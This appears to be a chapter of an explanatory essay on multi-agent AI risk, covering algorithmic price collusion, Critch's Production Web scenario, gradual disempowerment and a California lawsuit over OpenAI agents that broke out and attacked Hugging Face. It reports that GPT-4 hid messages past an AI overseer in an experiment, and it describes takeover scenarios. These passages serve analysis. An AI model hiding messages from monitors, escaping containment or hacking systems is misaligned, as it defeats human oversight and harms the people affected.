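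*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had told the government about similar but more limited progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for code-breaking and secure communications, and the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work. VandeHei adds that it is unclear whether all of them did. In their joint statement, the companies do not announce a pause. They say they have restricted access to the findings, and they agree with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) later reported that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause.

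Single-agent models can't represent a request to stop that one company might accept and another ignore. Neither can GATE, where one planner decides for everybody. *AI 2027* or a role-play exercise can easily include such a request. The race models explain why it would be hard to enforce, because a company that stops can't see whether the others have stopped too.

Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, so a third probably can as well, and it need not be American. If only one company had found them, through a rare insight, the government could have contained them by keeping one secret. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared China might steal the work. A pause would remove something worth stealing, but it would also leave American defenders knowing less about their own weaknesses.

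VandeHei also describes the NSA as something like a secret regulator, which examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and has led the administration to reject or pull back several. If so, a company's rivals may conclude that it has fallen behind when an official has in fact delayed its model. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, that mistake could make everyone safer, because a team that thinks it is well ahead has less reason to cut corners.

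Fixing the weaknesses depends on the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor write about, because everyone who uses the old cryptography has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing it in their own systems several years from now, but have moved their target to the first half of 2027. They are rich software companies that understand the danger. A regional bank or a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment will need longer, while an attacker can start the day the method leaks.

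## Harm that no single agent intends

Nobody working on code-breaking AI wants criminals to read hospital records. It could happen anyway, because companies find weaknesses in encryption faster than hospitals can replace their equipment.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example from 2011, in which two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed the same biology textbook for $24 million. Very simple rules can cause this. If one seller always charges 27% more than the other, and the other charges 0.2% less than the first, both prices rise by about 27% a round. A $50 book passes $24 million after 56 rounds, although neither seller wants a price that no one will pay.

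A world of many AIs, in which none can simply impose its goals, could still produce bad results. People who fear a single ruling AI often hope for such a world, but the two textbook sellers had no ruler either, and the result was still bad.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could be better for some of them without making the others worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete.

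To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated traffic scenes, while copies without this training failed in two. Each model had learned its own country's rule correctly, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault.

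Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a test in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. An agent gains by taking more, but if the group takes too much, the resource collapses and everyone loses. Of the 15 models tested, even the best kept the resource going only 54% of the time.

One example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed and both adopted it, margins rose by 28%. This is strong evidence that the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other, though the price data don't show how. Nobody has to instruct them to do this. If a rival matches its price cuts within minutes, a program can learn that cutting prices doesn't pay.

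The language models in these examples are several generations old. Better models should miscoordinate less, because agents with the same goal can usually coordinate by talking. Conflict and collusion, however, come from incentives, and Hammond and colleagues warn that greater ability could make both problems worse. For example, an AI that is better at catching fish for its owner can also empty the lake sooner.

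### Processes that outlast their members

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more general pattern in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result even if somebody disturbs it, and no matter which agents carry out its steps.

Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. If you wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to separate that friend from the others.

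Races between AI companies can work like this too. If the leader slows down to be careful, another company takes the lead, and the race continues.

A feedback loop keeps such a process going, and Critch doesn't treat the process as an agent with its own goal. In an economy, for example, competition rewards firms that produce faster and removes those that don't, whoever runs them. Some of these processes are useful, and Critch supports a proposal to have organisations compete to find better ways of regulating AI.

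### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a story about companies, which goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers publish a method that makes AI much better at planning and using language. Rival companies turn it into software that advises managers, and managers discover that it can do almost their whole job.
2. Companies that keep human managers decide more slowly and lose business, so companies in nearly every industry automate.
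3. The most automated companies do more and more of their business with each other. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robotic factories form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have retired on generous terms.
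5. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. It is hard to bring a legal case against companies that sell good products so cheaply.
6. People eventually agree that something has gone badly wrong, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have any reason to keep people content. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

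Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. A much faster version takes a couple of years and starts with programs that broker deals for a fee. All of these versions end the same way, and saving the banks or fixing one company would change only the steps that lead there.

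The crucial change is that automated companies come to sell mostly to each other instead of to people. A company that makes 90% of its sales to people will go bankrupt if it poisons them, but one that makes 99% of its sales to other automated companies would lose at most 1% of its sales. People still own these companies, at least on paper, so any account of this scenario has to include a reason why ownership does them so little good.

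### Would companies that served their owners do this?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under Critch's post that competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders would automate as fast as any other, join the same trading network and grow about as quickly. It would then spend its wealth on whatever the shareholders wanted, presumably including breathable air. If the AI didn't serve the shareholders, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy would be ordinary alignment research.

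Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards never reach an agreement.

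To show how small departures compound, Critch noted that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison is fair if nothing corrects the errors along the way, but a board that can still replace its AI corrects them.

Christiano answered that it is a textbook case of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further and further from what they really want. This part of the dispute is mostly about what to call misalignment, since both sides describe the same AI and think it is dangerous.

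They also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano thought very little, because looking after people would cost only a small part of a huge economy. If everyone else reinvested 99% of their income and he reinvested 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his argument.)

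Critch expected small advantages to matter more. People who want influence would invest in the most ruthless companies or copy them, and those companies would cooperate easily because they share a simple aim. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would lose money and wouldn't last long. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but companies that served their shareholders could make the same deal.

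Another participant argued that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had around two-fifths of the world economy and regulate companies for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. The participant thought honesty alone from these governments' AI advisers would be enough for them to hear about the danger in time. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single agency.

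Christiano's objection seems right about the ending of the story, since it is hard to see how AIs that served their owners would let them suffocate without warning them. But the objection applies less well to harms that each owner mostly passes on to others.

Imagine 1,000 companies, each with one owner and an AI that serves that owner perfectly. Each company can earn $10 million by draining water from a shared river basin, but doing so causes $30 million of damage, spread equally over all 1,000 owners. An owner whose company drains water gains $10 million and bears only $30,000 of that damage, so every AI correctly advises its owner to go ahead. When every company drains water, each owner gains $10 million but loses $30 million, and so ends up $20 million worse off.

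Aligning each AI better with its owner doesn't solve this problem. The owners need a rule that binds all of them, and their AIs might be very good at negotiating one. Critch and Christiano each saw some value in the other's work, but Critch wanted more research on that kind of bargaining, while Christiano thought that aligning individual systems would usually achieve more.

### Gradual disempowerment

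*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from companies to whole societies. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present, but not automatically. Voting and shopping help keep them serving people's interests, as does the fact that none of them can run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

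| System | Why it has to serve people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages | AI does the work, and companies sell mainly to each other |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AIs create, select and spread ideas |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials to cooperate | AI supplies the revenue, the force and the administration |

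The next premise is that these systems will drift away from what people want as they stop needing people. A general strike, for example, forces a government to negotiate only if it needs the strikers' work. Losses of human influence in different systems also reinforce one another. Rich automated companies can lobby the state, for instance, and the state can use AI to shape what people think of its policies. If this goes far enough, people may be unable to reverse it. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover and without sudden jumps in AI capabilities.

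*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes critical of the paper, still accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.

Some critics object that it doesn't matter who makes the decisions if people still receive the profits. If AI made the economy ten times as large and wages fell to nothing, a 10% tax would raise as much money as the entire economy produces today, and people could live very well on that without working.

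But somebody would have to keep collecting the tax for people who could no longer strike or withhold their own taxes. Private ownership has gaps too, because many people own no shares, and those who do may struggle to buy a stake in every new AI business. Humans can also lose control of wealth without any AI disobeying its instructions. Suppose a billionaire sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AIs in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees, and tells them to reinvest everything it earns. The AIs may follow these instructions perfectly for centuries without paying anyone.

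A stronger objection is that people would see what was happening. If AI systems were honest enough to give useful advice, at least some shareholders, ministers and generals would learn that they were losing control and would fight to keep it. Power would then probably end up with a few people rather than with nobody. Kulveit has replied that most AIs will work for organisations, which have an interest in their own survival and serve people less faithfully than they appear to. That is true of many organisations, but some have a person at the top who can give orders. The objection therefore weakens the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it gives little reason to think that people who aren't at the top would keep theirs.

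The sociological objection is that the argument leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them. In these scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to upheaval.

People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could cause major conflict before AI has taken much power. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

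This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that resistance is much more likely to succeed before the jobs have gone than after, because workers can stop an economy that still needs them.

### When many actors are safer than one

Several actors can provide some protections that a single one can't. Rivals can expose each other's failures and resist an attempt to take over. They may also make different mistakes, so one may report a problem that another exploits, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. And if one developer gives its AI bad values, people can turn to another developer, whereas a singleton's values might last as long as it does.

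How much this helps depends on whether one failure is survivable. Say that any developer's AI has a 10% chance of turning out dangerous. If one AI runs everything, the chance of disaster is 10%. With five equally powerful AIs whose faults are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%, but the chance that three or more are dangerous is under 1%. Five AIs are therefore much safer than one if a sound majority can contain the others, and much more dangerous if a single bad AI can do irreparable damage.

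As Millidge pointed out, other AIs can contain a rogue AI only if attack is not much easier than defence. Four well-behaved AIs might stop a fifth from seizing power stations but fail to stop it from releasing a virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

The faults also have to be independent. If developers distilled all five AIs from the same flawed model, the chance that they are all dangerous could be close to 10% again, and there would be nobody to contain them.

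Rivals must also have a reason to check each other, as a company does when it can win customers by exposing a competitor's unsafe product. The petrol stations had a reason not to, since both earned more when neither cut its price. AIs assigned to monitor other AIs could also collude. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The researchers had told it to try, so the result measures ability rather than inclination.

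Even honest and varied rivals won't protect a shared river basin, because each gains by draining it. To protect it, they need an authority that can bind them all, such as a government or an enforceable treaty. Such an authority concentrates some power to make it safe to have many agents, but it can work with far less power than a singleton, which would control everything.

People also need some power over the rival AIs that doesn't depend on being useful to them. A balance of power between ten AIs protects each one from the other nine, but it protects people only if some of the AIs answer to them or all ten respect laws that people can still change. Otherwise, the ten could compete fiercely and all be indifferent to people, and competition might favour the ones that devoted the fewest resources to looking after people. Christiano's calculation is reassuring here if he is right that doing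 so takes few resources, because an AI that looked after people would fall behind its rivals only very slowly.

Today's situation partly meets these conditions. The leading developers are close rivals, and governments can still overrule them. But the developers' models share training data and possibly faults, and nobody knows whether defence will keep up with attack.

### Who is responsible?

Lawsuits are one way for a society to respond to harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The suit calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that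 harms the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

California bases its case on what OpenAI knew and did, which avoids most of the difficult questions about the agents. No single agent planned the whole attack, and no person ordered it, so a court that had to find the guilty agent, or decide whether the group had an intention of its own, might never finish. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

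OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Saying that every lab has identified the problem is a weak defence, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. It is a better argument for rules that cover every company. If a court makes only OpenAI slow down, a less careful rival could take its place, as Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process would predict.

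This case is also unusually simple because one company trained the models, set the exercises and ran the environment that failed to contain the agents. In a market of agents, those jobs could be split among several companies in different countries. Hammond and colleagues list liability for harm that no single AI system caused as one of the problems that still need work.

The usual test of whether someone caused a harm is whether it would have happened without them, and this test fails when there are more than enough contributors to cause the harm. If seven companies take water from a river and any five would have run it dry, each can truthfully say the river would have dried up without it.

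California's courts held three lead paint manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance without requiring proof of whose paint was on which wall. Each was liable because it had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that the paint was dangerous. Courts could treat AI companies similarly, by asking what each one knew and whether it took reasonable precautions.

A court can hold a company responsible for ignoring a danger it knew about, but this would do little to prevent the Production Web, because in Critch's story most companies sell good products at low prices and for years nobody can point to a victim. A legislature could act earlier, for example by requiring automated companies to keep auditable records or by limiting how much a board may delegate, but it would have to do so while the companies were still making almost everyone better off.
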